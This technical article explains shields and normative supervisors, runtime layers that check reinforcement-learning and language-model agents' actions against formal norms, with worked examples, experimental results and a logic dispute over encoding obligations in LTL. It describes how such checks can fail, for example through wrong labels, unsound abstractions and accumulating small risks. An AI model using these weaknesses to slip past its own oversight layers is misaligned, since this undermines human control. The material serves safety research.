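# Shields and normative supervisors: formal norms as runtime checks on learned agents

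## What does it mean to check a learned agent's actions against formal norms?

Runtime norm checking is a way of controlling an artificial agent whose behaviour comes from training. Engineers write rules of conduct in a formal logic and put a separate program, or layer, around the agent. While the agent runs, the layer checks its actions against the rules and allows, replaces or blocks them. The agent may be a program that learned by trial and error from numerical rewards, a method called reinforcement learning, or a language model that operates other software. People can read the layer's rules, whereas what the agent has learned is stored as numbers that are hard to interpret.

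In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player's figure eats food pellets in a maze with two ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a special pellet, the ghosts are "scared" for a while, and eating one earns 200 points, so an agent trained on the score learns to hunt them. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) adds a layer that enforces the rule that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, without changing the trained agent. Suppose a scared ghost is just north of Pac-Man and the agent rates going north highest. The layer uses the positions to derive that moving north would count as eating the ghost, and removes that move from the list of five (four directions and stopping). The agent then takes the best remaining move. If every move would break some rule, the layer returns the least bad ones. Other designs let the agent propose going north, then replace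 or refuse the move.

### The agent being checked

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a function P(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In Pac-Man, a state records where the figures and pellets are. The rewards come from the score, which rises by 10 points for a pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and falls by 1 for each move.

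A policy, written π, maps each state to an action. To find a good one, many methods estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s with action a

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In Q-learning, the method behind the Pac-Man agent, each move corrects the estimate. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives the rule as

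Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α sets the size of the correction and the maximum runs over the actions a′ open in the new state. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

These formulas include no norms. Stepping onto a scared ghost brings 199 points at once and stepping onto a pellet brings 9, and the Q-values reflect the difference. A designer could subtract points for eating ghosts, but Neufeld and colleagues point out that the agent would then need retraining from scratch whenever the norms changed. Q-values suit an outside layer because they rank all the actions, so the agent still has a sensible second choice when the layer removes the first.

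Language-model agents, by contrast, act by producing text, some of which is a request to run a tool, such as searching the web, executing code or sending a query to another program. Surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then continues. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting such agents to external tools. It also contrasts these agents with older software agents, which ran on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans. A developer could trace the reasoning of a classic rule-based system step by step, but a language model's knowledge is spread over billions of numerical weights. The tool call is therefore the natural place for a check, since it is a definite event with a name and arguments and comes before any effect on the world.

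### Obligations, permissions and exceptions

Deontic logic, the family of logics for reasoning about norms, adds an operator O to ordinary logic. O(p) means "p is obligatory". Forbidding p is the same as requiring not p, so we can define prohibition as F(p) = O(¬p), where ¬ means "not".

Permission can be weak or strong. Weak permission is the absence of a prohibition: P(p) = ¬O(¬p). Strong permission is an explicit statement that p is allowed, and it works as an exception to a prohibition. The difference matters when someone edits the norm base, the set of norms that the layer applies. If a hospital's norm base says nothing about staff photographing wards, photography is weakly permitted, and a new ban ends that permission. An explicit permission for the hospital's press officer can still hold under the same ban.

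An agent violates the obligation O(p) when O(p) is in force and p is false. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni note in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that permissions cannot be violated. Someone who is permitted to enter a room but stays outside has broken no rule.

Most norms are conditional. O(p | q) means that p is obligatory when q is true, as in a duty to lock the door at night. Once night falls, the unconditional obligation O(lock) follows, which logicians call factual detachment. Neufeld distinguishes duties that hold for as long as their condition holds, such as wearing a helmet while cycling, from duties to get something done eventually, such as going shopping when a spouse asks. A layer that checks one moment at a time can detect a violation of the helmet duty, but it can't detect a violation of the shopping duty unless the norm sets a deadline.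 Neufeld's dissertation covers only duties of the first kind.

Norms also tend to use words that appear nowhere in an agent's data. Constitutive norms link the two by making one thing count as another in a given context. Suppose a rule prohibits violating patient privacy and an agent opens file X. "Opening file X" and "violating privacy" are different propositions, so the prohibition covers the act only if there is a further norm that opening file X counts as violating privacy. In Pac-Man the agent's vocabulary contains "north" but not "eat", so Neufeld and colleagues added the norm that moving north counts as eating the ghost when the ghost is scared and within reach of the northern cell. Because the ghost also moves and Pac-Man cannot predict where it will go, they cautiously counted any move that could reasonably end in eating the ghost as eating it.

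Real norm bases also contain conflicts. Speeding is forbidden, yet a parent driving a dying child to hospital ought to speed. Sometimes two duties are compatible in general and conflict only because of the facts, as when a shift at work coincides with a mother's birthday party. In classical logic, adding premises never invalidates a proved conclusion. In a defeasible logic it can, because rules hold by default and a stronger rule or an exception can defeat them. The ban on speeding then applies on an ordinary day, but the higher-ranked emergency rule overrides it on the way to hospital, so nobody has to rewrite the ban to allow for emergencies.

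### Duties that begin with a violation

Some obligations apply only after another has been violated. A borrower ought to return a library book on time and, failing that, ought to pay a fine. Logicians call the second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. Neufeld distinguishes cases where meeting the second duty makes up for the breach, as paying the fine might, from cases where it only makes the situation less bad.

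The philosopher James William Forrester published the best-known example of the less-bad kind in 1984. It rests on two legal assumptions, that all murder is forbidden and that violent murder is worse than gentle murder. As Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets it out, the argument runs in essence as follows:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. It ought to be the case that, if Smith murders Jones, Smith murders Jones gently.
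3. Smith does murder Jones.
4. From 2 and 3, Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. If Smith murders Jones gently, then Smith murders Jones.
6. From 4 and 5, Smith ought to murder Jones.

Line 6 contradicts line 1, although the starting assumptions look consistent. The derivation uses three principles. The first derives a plain duty from a conditional duty and a true condition (line 4). The second turns a duty to do p into a duty to do q whenever p implies q (line 6). The third rules out having both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. Forrester suspected the second principle. Joaquin rejects it too, arguing that "ought" applies to commands and not to descriptions of what someone does. Others have looked for the fault in the scope of the operator or in the choice of logic, and Joaquin found no consensus as of 2023.

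The same problem arises without murder or the adverb, as in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. The example has four premises: (1) you ought to keep your promise; (2) it ought to be that, if you keep it, you do not apologise; (3) if you do not keep it, you ought to apologise; and (4) you do not keep it. In standard deontic logic, the simplest system with an O operator, the first two premises yield a duty not to apologise and the last two yield a duty to apologise. If we accept such conflicts as genuine moral dilemmas and drop the principle that excludes them, then in the standard system and its close relatives a single conflict makes everything obligatory, and therefore everything forbidden.

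A runtime checker built on standard deontic logic would break down when the agent violates a norm, which is when the agent most needs to know what to do next. Defeasible deontic logics are of interest because they can represent both a broken duty and the duty that arises from breaking it.

### Rules about sequences of states

A different tradition writes its rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how a sequence of states unfolds. It adds a handful of operators to ordinary logic:

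| Formula | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p holds in the next state | X stopped: the car has stopped one step from now |
| F p | p holds now or at some later point | F goal: the agent eventually reaches the goal |
| G p | p holds now and always | G ¬danger: the agent never enters a dangerous state |
| p U q | q holds at some point, and p holds until then | wait U green: the agent waits until the light is green |

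Operators can be combined. For example, G, an implication and some nested Xs can express the rule that whenever one signal rises, a second must rise within five steps. To evaluate such formulas, a layer needs a labelling function, which maps each raw state to the simple facts true in it, such as a pair of coordinates to "danger" or "goal". Checking deontic rules also requires a labelling function, and a wrong label makes either kind of check unreliable.

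LTL has no operator for "ought". The formula G ¬danger is false of a run that passes through danger, but the obligation to avoid danger still holds while the agent is violating it. Researchers disagree about whether temporal formulas can nevertheless represent obligations.

### Verifying, monitoring and enforcing

Formal rules can be applied before a system is deployed or while it runs. In offline verification, engineers prove before deployment that every possible run of the system satisfies its specification. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) explain in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that this suits learning systems poorly because their behaviour is not known in advance and is often partly random. Runtime monitoring works without a proof in advance, checking the actual run and reporting when it breaks the specification. Runtime enforcement also changes or blocks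 actions so that the specification holds.

Enforcing a norm takes more than giving a monitor the power to intervene. Könighofer and colleagues observe that most monitors judge only the events so far and ignore what the environment might do next. An enforcer that waits for the first sign of a breach may act too late, since a car, for example, needs to brake well before it reaches an obstacle. The enforcer must also decide quickly, because the environment keeps changing while it computes. For enforcers that correct an agent's choices, *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) states two requirements: the combined system satisfies the specification, and the enforcer intervenes only when safe behaviour would otherwise be in danger. The second requirement rules out an enforcer that keeps a car safe by never letting it drive.

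An enforcer can act before or after the agent chooses an action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines both versions for shields, which are enforcers computed from a temporal-logic specification and a model of the environment. A pre-shield takes the current state and returns the set of acceptable actions, from which the agent picks, so the learning algorithm must be able to work with a restricted set of actions. When no action is safe enough, the pre-shield offers the least risky ones, much as the Pac-Man layer does. A post-shield takes the state and the chosen action and returns the agent's choice if it is safe. Otherwise it returns a fallback, which the designer has to choose: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. For language-model agents, checking afterwards is often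 more practical because nobody can list every possible tool call with all its arguments in advance, though a layer can still withhold whole tools beforehand.

### Where the idea came from

Checking a learned agent's actions against formal norms draws on three lines of work. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor" for armed military robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within its limits. It sat between the robot's controller and its weapons, and allowed lethal force only if no active prohibition applied, some obligation required it, and the expected collateral damage was acceptable. In one simulation a drone proposed to attack enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor suppressed the strike under a rule protecting cultural property. Meanwhile, researchers on multi-agent systems were working with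 software agents that plan from explicit beliefs and goals, and adding components that reject norm-violating plans. The third line is program verification. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) classifies shields as a form of runtime enforcement, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied them to learning agents. Its shield works without knowledge of the learning algorithm's inner workings, but requires an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. In its experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. In 2026 Pranger and Könighofer still found few applications of shielding in reinforcement-learning research, which they blamed on the effort of modelling and the lack of convenient tools.

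In both Arkin's governor and the Pac-Man layer, another system decides what is worth doing, and logic limits how it may do it. Neufeld and colleagues claim that their layer makes an amoral agent behave, in certain contexts, as a moral one might, not that it is the architecture of an artificial moral agent. Much of the earlier work in machine ethics was more ambitious and aimed to build a machine that reasons explicitly from ethical principles to the right action. The two approaches use the same logics, one to check decisions and the other to make them, and it remains open which use serves AI ethics better.

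## How does a shield block unsafe actions?

To intervene in time, a shield must compute in advance which actions leave a safe way to continue. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues set out the classical method for learned agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They treat the agent and its environment as two players in a game and solve the game before the agent starts to learn. The shield then allows only moves after which the agent can still avoid losing.

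### From a formula to a game

Building a shield starts with a safety specification, which requires that something bad never happens. Any violation can be detected after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. An example is "the tank never runs dry." The requirement "the agent eventually reaches the goal" doesn't qualify, because an agent that hasn't arrived yet may still arrive, but adding a deadline makes it a safety specification.

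Standard algorithms translate a safety specification from LTL into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the facts and actions of a run one step at a time. It stores only the information needed to check the specification. Each of its states is either safe or an error state, and a run satisfies the specification if the automaton never enters an error state.

Engineers then supply an abstraction of the environment, a second automaton that describes roughly how the environment can respond to each action. It may list several possible results for one action, without probabilities. It can be finite even if the real environment has infinitely many states, but it has to include everything the real environment might do.

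The two automata together define the game, in which each state pairs a state of the safety automaton with a state of the abstraction. The environment supplies an observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent's side responds with an action. The agent's side wins if play never reaches an error. A winning strategy works whichever permitted observations the environment supplies, so it also works in real environments, which are seldom hostile.

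The winning region, W, is the set of game states from which the agent's side can avoid errors forever. To find it, an algorithm starts with all the safe states and deletes each one in which every action might lead outside the set. It repeats this until nothing more drops out. The shield then applies a simple rule:

allowed(s) = { a : every possible result of taking a in s lies in W }

### A corridor worked by hand

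Suppose a robot moves left or right along a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D. The floor is hot in B and D, and the robot must not spend two steps in a row on a hot floor. The rule in LTL is G(hot → X ¬hot). Its safety automaton has three states: "last floor cool", "last floor hot" and "error".

In the abstraction, moves succeed in A, B and C, but the wheels may slip in D and leave the robot where it is. Moving into the wall at either end also leaves it in place. Since each cell is always hot or always cool, the cell determines the automaton's state, and the game has only five states: the four cells and the error.

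| Game state | Left may lead to | Right may lead to | In W? | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cool) | A | B | yes | left, right |
| B (hot) | A | C | yes | left, right |
| C (cool) | B | D | yes | left |
| D (hot) | C or error | error | no | nothing |

The algorithm starts with A, B, C and D. In D, moving right keeps the robot on the hot floor and moving left may too, so the algorithm removes D. In the next round, "right" is no longer safe in C, but "left" still leads to B, so C stays. The algorithm removes no other states, so W is {A, B, C}. The shield therefore blocks "right" in C, even though arriving in D does not itself break a rule.

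If the wheels might slip in B as well, B would be deleted along with D, and then C would be too, because both its moves lead to deleted cells. Only A would remain, and the shield would only let the robot push against the left wall. A cautious abstraction can therefore produce a shield that keeps the robot safe but stops it from doing anything useful.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must neither run dry nor overflow, and after switching, the inflow valve must keep its new setting for three seconds. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it may close again, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit comes from solving the game, which has 602 states, and is not stated in the specification.

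### Shielding before and after the choice

A pre-shield effectively places the agent in a smaller MDP without the unsafe actions. A post-shield also works with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues let an agent with a post-shield rank several actions. The shield takes the highest-ranked safe action, and chooses a safe action itself only if all the ranked actions are unsafe.

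If the agent is still learning, it needs some reward for the action that the shield rejected. It can record a penalty and learn that the action is bad without carrying it out. Or it can record the reward that the replacement action earned, but then it isn't penalized for proposing unsafe actions and may keep doing so. Neither choice guarantees that the trained agent will stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

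An algorithm can still find the best policy with a shield in place. The environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs converges here too. This holds if the agent can observe the shield's state and the way the shield picks replacement actions does not change over time.

### What the guarantee depends on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield meets both requirements for an enforcer, correctness and minimal interference, and always leaves the agent at least one allowed action. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with events so far, taking that action creates a positive probability of violation whatever the agent does next.

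Both guarantees depend on the abstraction being sound. The game is defined so that the agent's side wins automatically once the environment does something the abstraction rules out, so the shield is not built to handle such events. If the engineers of the corridor robot overlooked the slippery floor in B, the shield would let the robot enter B and break the rule there.

The labels must also be correct. If the labelling function places the robot in B when it is in C, the shield allows the move into D. Finally, the winning region must not be empty, and the robot must start inside it, since no shield can help a robot that starts in D. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* omits this last condition from its list of assumptions, although its proof of correctness relies on it.

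### The first experiments

The 2017 experiments covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. Computing a shield took 2 seconds for a 9 × 9 grid with walls and bombs, 0.6 seconds for a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, 2 seconds for the car and less than a second for the tank. The researchers had an exact abstraction for both grids, but one is rarely available in real applications.

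The car had to circle a block without hitting a wall. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, agents with and without a shield both reached the best policy, but the shielded ones reached it much sooner. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing needlessly without rescued divers. The shield prevented every violation without changing learning performance.

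Alshiekh and colleagues showed learning speed only as curves, without a single figure for the gain. Part of the gain came from ranking actions rather than from safety itself, because an agent that submitted three ranked actions could update up to four estimates in one step. In the larger grid, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

### When some risk is unavoidable

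The classical construction requires the agent to stay safe under every possible event, however unlikely. This can be too strict in a random environment. If every action carries a one-in-a-million chance of an eventual violation, the winning region is empty and the shield cannot allow any action.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, measured the risk instead. For each action a, they computed val(a), the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve after taking a. A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates such probabilities from an MDP, did this work. Writing "best" for the smallest value among the available actions, and δ for a threshold between 0 and 1, the shield allows a if

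δ · val(a) ≤ best

Suppose three actions have risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.30, and δ is 0.5. The shield multiplies each risk by δ, giving 0.01, 0.015 and 0.15, and blocks any action whose result is above the lowest risk, 0.02. It therefore blocks only the third action. A δ of 0.5 allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, here 0.04. A δ of 1 would allow only the safest action, and a δ of 0.05 would allow all three.

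Because the threshold is relative, the agent always has at least one action left, even when every option is dangerous. However, this also makes the shield more lenient in bad situations. If the safest action had a risk of 0.40, the same δ would allow actions with risks of up to 0.80.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man, where the goal was to avoid being caught by ghosts. They learned how ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. They left food pellets out of the safety model because pellets do not affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. In one maze, this cut the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². They also looked only ten steps ahead and treated each ghost separately, so the model checker worked on many smaller models of roughly a million states each. The results below come from 300 training games per maze.

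| Maze | Time to compute the shield | Average score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, 1 ghost | 10 minutes | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6, 2 ghosts | 18 minutes | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10, 3 ghosts | 61 minutes | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25, 4 ghosts | 5.5 hours | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts, a ten-step lookahead was too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

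### Why small risks add up

The value val(a) is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible after taking action a. An agent that takes a slightly risky action at every step can therefore build up a large total risk even though each action passes the test. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two decisions. The safest policy fails with probability 0.10. Each decision also offers a riskier action with a value of 0.19, which the shield allows when δ is 0.5. An agent that takes both riskier actions fails with probability 0.271. Shields of this kind therefore don't limit the overall probability of a violation.

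A better formula would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the acceptable risk is 0.5, and chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, while a policy that chooses it in both has a risk of 1. When an agent in the left room picks the fatal action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. Blocking the action may interfere with an acceptable policy, but always allowing such actions will let the unacceptable one through.

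Heck and colleagues proved that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with just five states in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with an acceptable agent. The classical shield does both when the limit is zero.

They then built shields that give up part of one guarantee. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about branches it cannot observe. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best about those branches, and it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. The most useful design starts by allowing only the safest actions, then adds choices observed in logs of the agent's behaviour whenever the total risk stays within the limit. It was significantly more permissive than the other safe shields, but it can need very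 large logs. It must also wait until an episode ends to add choices, because updating during a run can let unsafe policies through.

### Computing the shield while the agent runs

Computing a shield in advance means analysing every state, including those the agent will never visit. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* introduced a way to avoid this for agents that make decisions only at certain points, such as a robot that chooses a direction at each crossing. While the robot drives down a corridor, the shield analyses what could happen after the robot reaches the next crossing. It builds a small MDP that covers the other agents' possible movements over a fixed number of steps, and computes the risk of each option before the robot arrives. If another agent makes a decision in the meantime, the shield can update the result.

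In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested shielding on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through a maze, collects apples and tries not to collide. They timed 200 shield computations for each setting. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about 3 seconds at worst, and the time grew exponentially from there. With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, a simple Q-learning agent never lost a training game to a collision. It then won 96 of 100 games with the shield, compared with 54 for an agent trained and run without one.

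The method has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the agent needs a harmless action, such as waiting, in case the shield doesn't finish in time. If the agent has to decide at every step, the shield has almost no time to compute. The shield can also miss a danger just beyond its horizon, leaving the agent in a position where every option is risky.

Könighofer and colleagues also asked whether agents learn to be safe under a shield. They trained neural-network agents with and without shields, then played 1,000 games with each. With an "informed" shield, the agent received a penalty of 100 points for every action the shield blocked. An agent rewarded for aggressive play won the following numbers of games:

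| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, strict | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, permissive | 741 | 925 |

Agents trained under a shield did worse once it was removed, and in most of the experiments they also broke the safety rule more often than agents trained without one. An ordinary shield prevents the collisions that an agent would learn from. Penalties for actions that might lead to a crash several steps later helped only partly, perhaps because they are harder to learn from than the crash itself. When a shield was active during play, how the agents had been trained made little difference.

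### Rules that change at runtime

All these shields assume a fixed specification, but a robot exploring an unknown building discovers new obstacles, and each one adds a rule about where it must not be. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) divide the work between preparation and runtime. They split the area around the robot into grid cells and compute one small shield in advance for each rule of the form "never enter this cell". Preparing for every combination of obstacles would be infeasible, since even their coarsest grid had 400 cells and hence 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations.

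At runtime the robot sees which cells contain obstacles and combines the corresponding shields. It may take an action only if all of them allow it. Such an action can still lead to a place where the shields have no allowed action in common, so the algorithm removes these dead ends repeatedly until none are left, as in the corridor example.

The robot's sensors have a limited range, so it may also detect an obstacle too late to avoid it. Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond that range as an obstacle, so the shield allows only actions that keep the robot inside the area it can see. If a newly computed shield offers no safe action from the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the old shield until a new one does offer a safe action. They prove that this method prevents collisions as long as the obstacles do not move.

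Preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes on a personal computer, depending on how fine the grid was. In 70 randomly generated navigation tasks, the average update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. The shielded robot never hit anything, though it sometimes got stuck. Speed is still a concern because the robot's motion was modelled in 0.1-second steps, and a real robot deciding at that rate could not wait several seconds for each update.

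### What size of environment is feasible

The size of the whole environment matters less than how much of it affects safety within the time the shield looks ahead. The Pac-Man shield handled 10¹² states because the problem split into pieces that a 2018 desktop computer could check separately. Online shielding never builds the full model, so its practical limit is how many steps it can look ahead. In Snake, one second of computing covered fewer than 20 steps. For continuous motion, Corsi and colleagues used grids over three quantities, the robot's two coordinates and its heading. Their finest grid has tens of thousands of cells, and each added quantity multiplies that number.

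Recent demonstrations are still mostly small. In 2026 Pranger and Könighofer demonstrated their shielding tools on two grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents had only a few accidents during training and earned high rewards early on. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that scales better than earlier ones based on linear programming and still gives strict guarantees, if engineers know the probabilities that govern safety.

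In a partly observed environment, the shield may not know which state the system is in. The dynamic shield treats whatever is out of sight as dangerous, which works for stationary obstacles but would not protect a robot from a person walking round a corner. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) builds a shield from data for continuous environments whose dynamics are unknown. It starts from a set of states that engineers already believe to be safe, and assumes that allowed actions keep the system inside that set with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. If ε is 0.01, that assumption alone guarantees only a 37% chance of staying inside for 100 steps, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

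## Can obligations be written in temporal logic?

Engineers must translate a norm base's obligations, prohibitions and permissions into LTL before a shield can enforce them. Researchers disagree about whether a faithful translation exists, partly because they mean different things by "translation".

### The dispute over a privacy law

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL might not be suitable for real-life norms. The argument rests on a fictional Privacy Act with three sections:

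1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it is a defence against the charge of collecting it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses the offence of collecting it. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so it broke the law by collecting medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed.

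Governatori then translated the Act into LTL. A prohibition became "this never happens". A permission, as the absence of a prohibition, became the negation of that formula, "this happens at some point", which LTL writes with F. After some adjustments for exceptions, the translation had four parts:

- If there is no court order, the company either never collects personal information or destroys it after collecting it.
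- court order → F collect
- G ¬collect → G ¬medical
- F collect → F medical

Here "collect" means collecting personal information and "medical" means collecting medical information. The company's conduct makes all four parts true. The first is true because the company destroyed the personal information, and the second because there was no court order. The third is true because the company did collect personal information, so the "if" part fails. The fourth is true because the company also collected medical information. Under this translation, the company's illegal conduct therefore counts as compliant. Governatori and Hashmi (2015), in *No Time for Compliance*, report a similar clash for norms that regulate business processes.

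Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in this translation and not in LTL. Having permission to collect data does not mean that one will eventually collect it. They instead describe the possible courses of events directly:

| Kind of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(court order ∨ (¬collect ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬court order ∧ collect) ∧ G((¬court order ∧ collect) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬court order → ¬medical) |
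| Violating | F(¬court order ∧ (medical ∨ (collect ∧ ¬F destroy))) |

Every run fits exactly one row. The company's run belongs in the last row because the company collected medical information without a court order. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2018 survey by the same three researchers, adds that a weakly compliant run would deserve a small sanction.

Governatori had already conceded that someone could work out which runs comply and then write formulas to match, but he called this "useless". His reasons were that people would have to do the legal reasoning first, and that they would learn nothing new by checking the same runs against the formulas. The second reason doesn't apply to a shield, because it applies the formulas to runs that nobody has examined, but somebody or something still has to work out what the norms require in each situation.

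A classical shield cannot enforce the formula in the weakly compliant row, because "F destroy" sets no deadline and the formula is therefore not a safety specification. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would set a time limit, which would remove the problem.

### Why no LTL operator can mean "obligatory"

In 2022 Neufeld and colleagues distinguished two ways of representing norms in LTL that the dispute had conflated. An explicit representation would be an LTL operator that means "obligatory", as O does in deontic logic. An implicit representation is a formula that describes the runs in which nobody violates the norm. They proved that an explicit representation is impossible, as Governatori had suspected, and defended the implicit representation that Alechina and colleagues had used.

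The proof concerns duties that hold for as long as their condition holds. A run complies with O(p | q) if p is true whenever q is true. Suppose LTL had an operator Ob(p, q) that meant "p is obligatory when q is true" and was true of exactly the runs that comply. For any obligation that an agent can comply with, let σ be a run that complies with it.

1. Since σ complies with the obligation, Ob(p, q) is true of σ.
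2. Since Ob(p, q) means that p is obligatory when q is true, its negation, ¬Ob(p, q), means that p is not obligatory when q is true. That is a permission to leave p undone.
3. Nobody can violate a permission, so every run complies with this one, including σ.
4. Truth has to match compliance, so ¬Ob(p, q) is true of σ.
5. Ob(p, q) and its negation are then both true of σ, which is a contradiction.

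The contradiction arises because the same behavior can comply with two statements that cannot both be true. For example, someone who locks the door every night complies with both "you must lock the door at night" and "you need not lock the door at night."

Step 4 assumes that truth must match compliance for permissions as well as obligations. A defender of explicit representation could require the match only for obligations, and G(q → p) ("whenever q is true, p is true") provides it. But the negation of this formula means that at some point q is true and p is false. That describes a violation, not a permission, so the formula still does not mean "p is obligatory when q is true".

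### Describing compliant behaviour

A compliance specification, as Neufeld and colleagues define it, is a formula that is true of exactly the compliant runs. For the conditional obligation O(p | q), it is G(q → p), so the duty to lock the door at night becomes G(night → locked). This formula is also true of a house where the door happens to be locked every night but nobody has a duty to lock it. That doesn't matter for a shield, which only has to keep the agent's behaviour within the norm.

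LTL has no way to let one rule override another, so exceptions have to be written into the conditions. If p is generally obligatory but may be omitted when q is true, the specification is G(¬q → p). If a duty to do p when q is true outranks a duty not to do p when r is true, the weaker duty is written to apply only when r is true and q is false. This is manageable for two norms, but writing a formula by hand for a whole traffic code would be laborious and error-prone.

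Neufeld and colleagues therefore automated the work. Their algorithm takes a norm base in defeasible deontic logic and a list of the facts that the labelling function can report. It then goes through every combination of those facts:

1. It gives the combination and the norm base to a theorem prover, which derives the obligations in force.
2. It checks whether the prover can also derive that each obligation is met.
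3. If some obligation is unmet, it adds the combination to a list of bad states.

The compliance specification is then a conjunction of formulas, each requiring that one bad combination never occurs. This partly answers Governatori's objection, because the prover reasons about each situation, though people still have to formalise the norms.

### A school zone worked by hand

Suppose a car's labelling function reports three facts: whether the car is in a school zone, whether it is driving fast, and whether there is an emergency. The norm base forbids driving fast in a school zone, with an exception for emergencies. Three facts give eight combinations:

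| School zone | Fast | Emergency | Duty in force | Bad state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | none | no |
| no | no | yes | none | no |
| no | yes | no | none | no |
| no | yes | yes | none | no |
| yes | no | no | do not drive fast | no |
| yes | no | yes | none, because of the exception | no |
| yes | yes | no | do not drive fast | **yes** |
| yes | yes | yes | none, because of the exception | no |

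Only the seventh combination is bad. The formula that Neufeld and colleagues print lists only the facts that are true in a bad state, which here gives

G ¬(zone ∧ fast)

This also forbids the last row, so the shield would stop an ambulance from driving fast past a school. The correct formula includes the absent fact as a negation:

G ¬(zone ∧ fast ∧ ¬emergency)

It is equivalent to G((zone ∧ ¬emergency) → ¬fast), which we would get by writing the exception into the condition by hand. The prover also needs absent facts stated as negations. Without them, it could not derive that a slow car in a school zone is meeting its duty, and the fifth row would count as bad too. Neufeld added these negations to the prover's input in the 2023 dissertation but left the printed formula unchanged.

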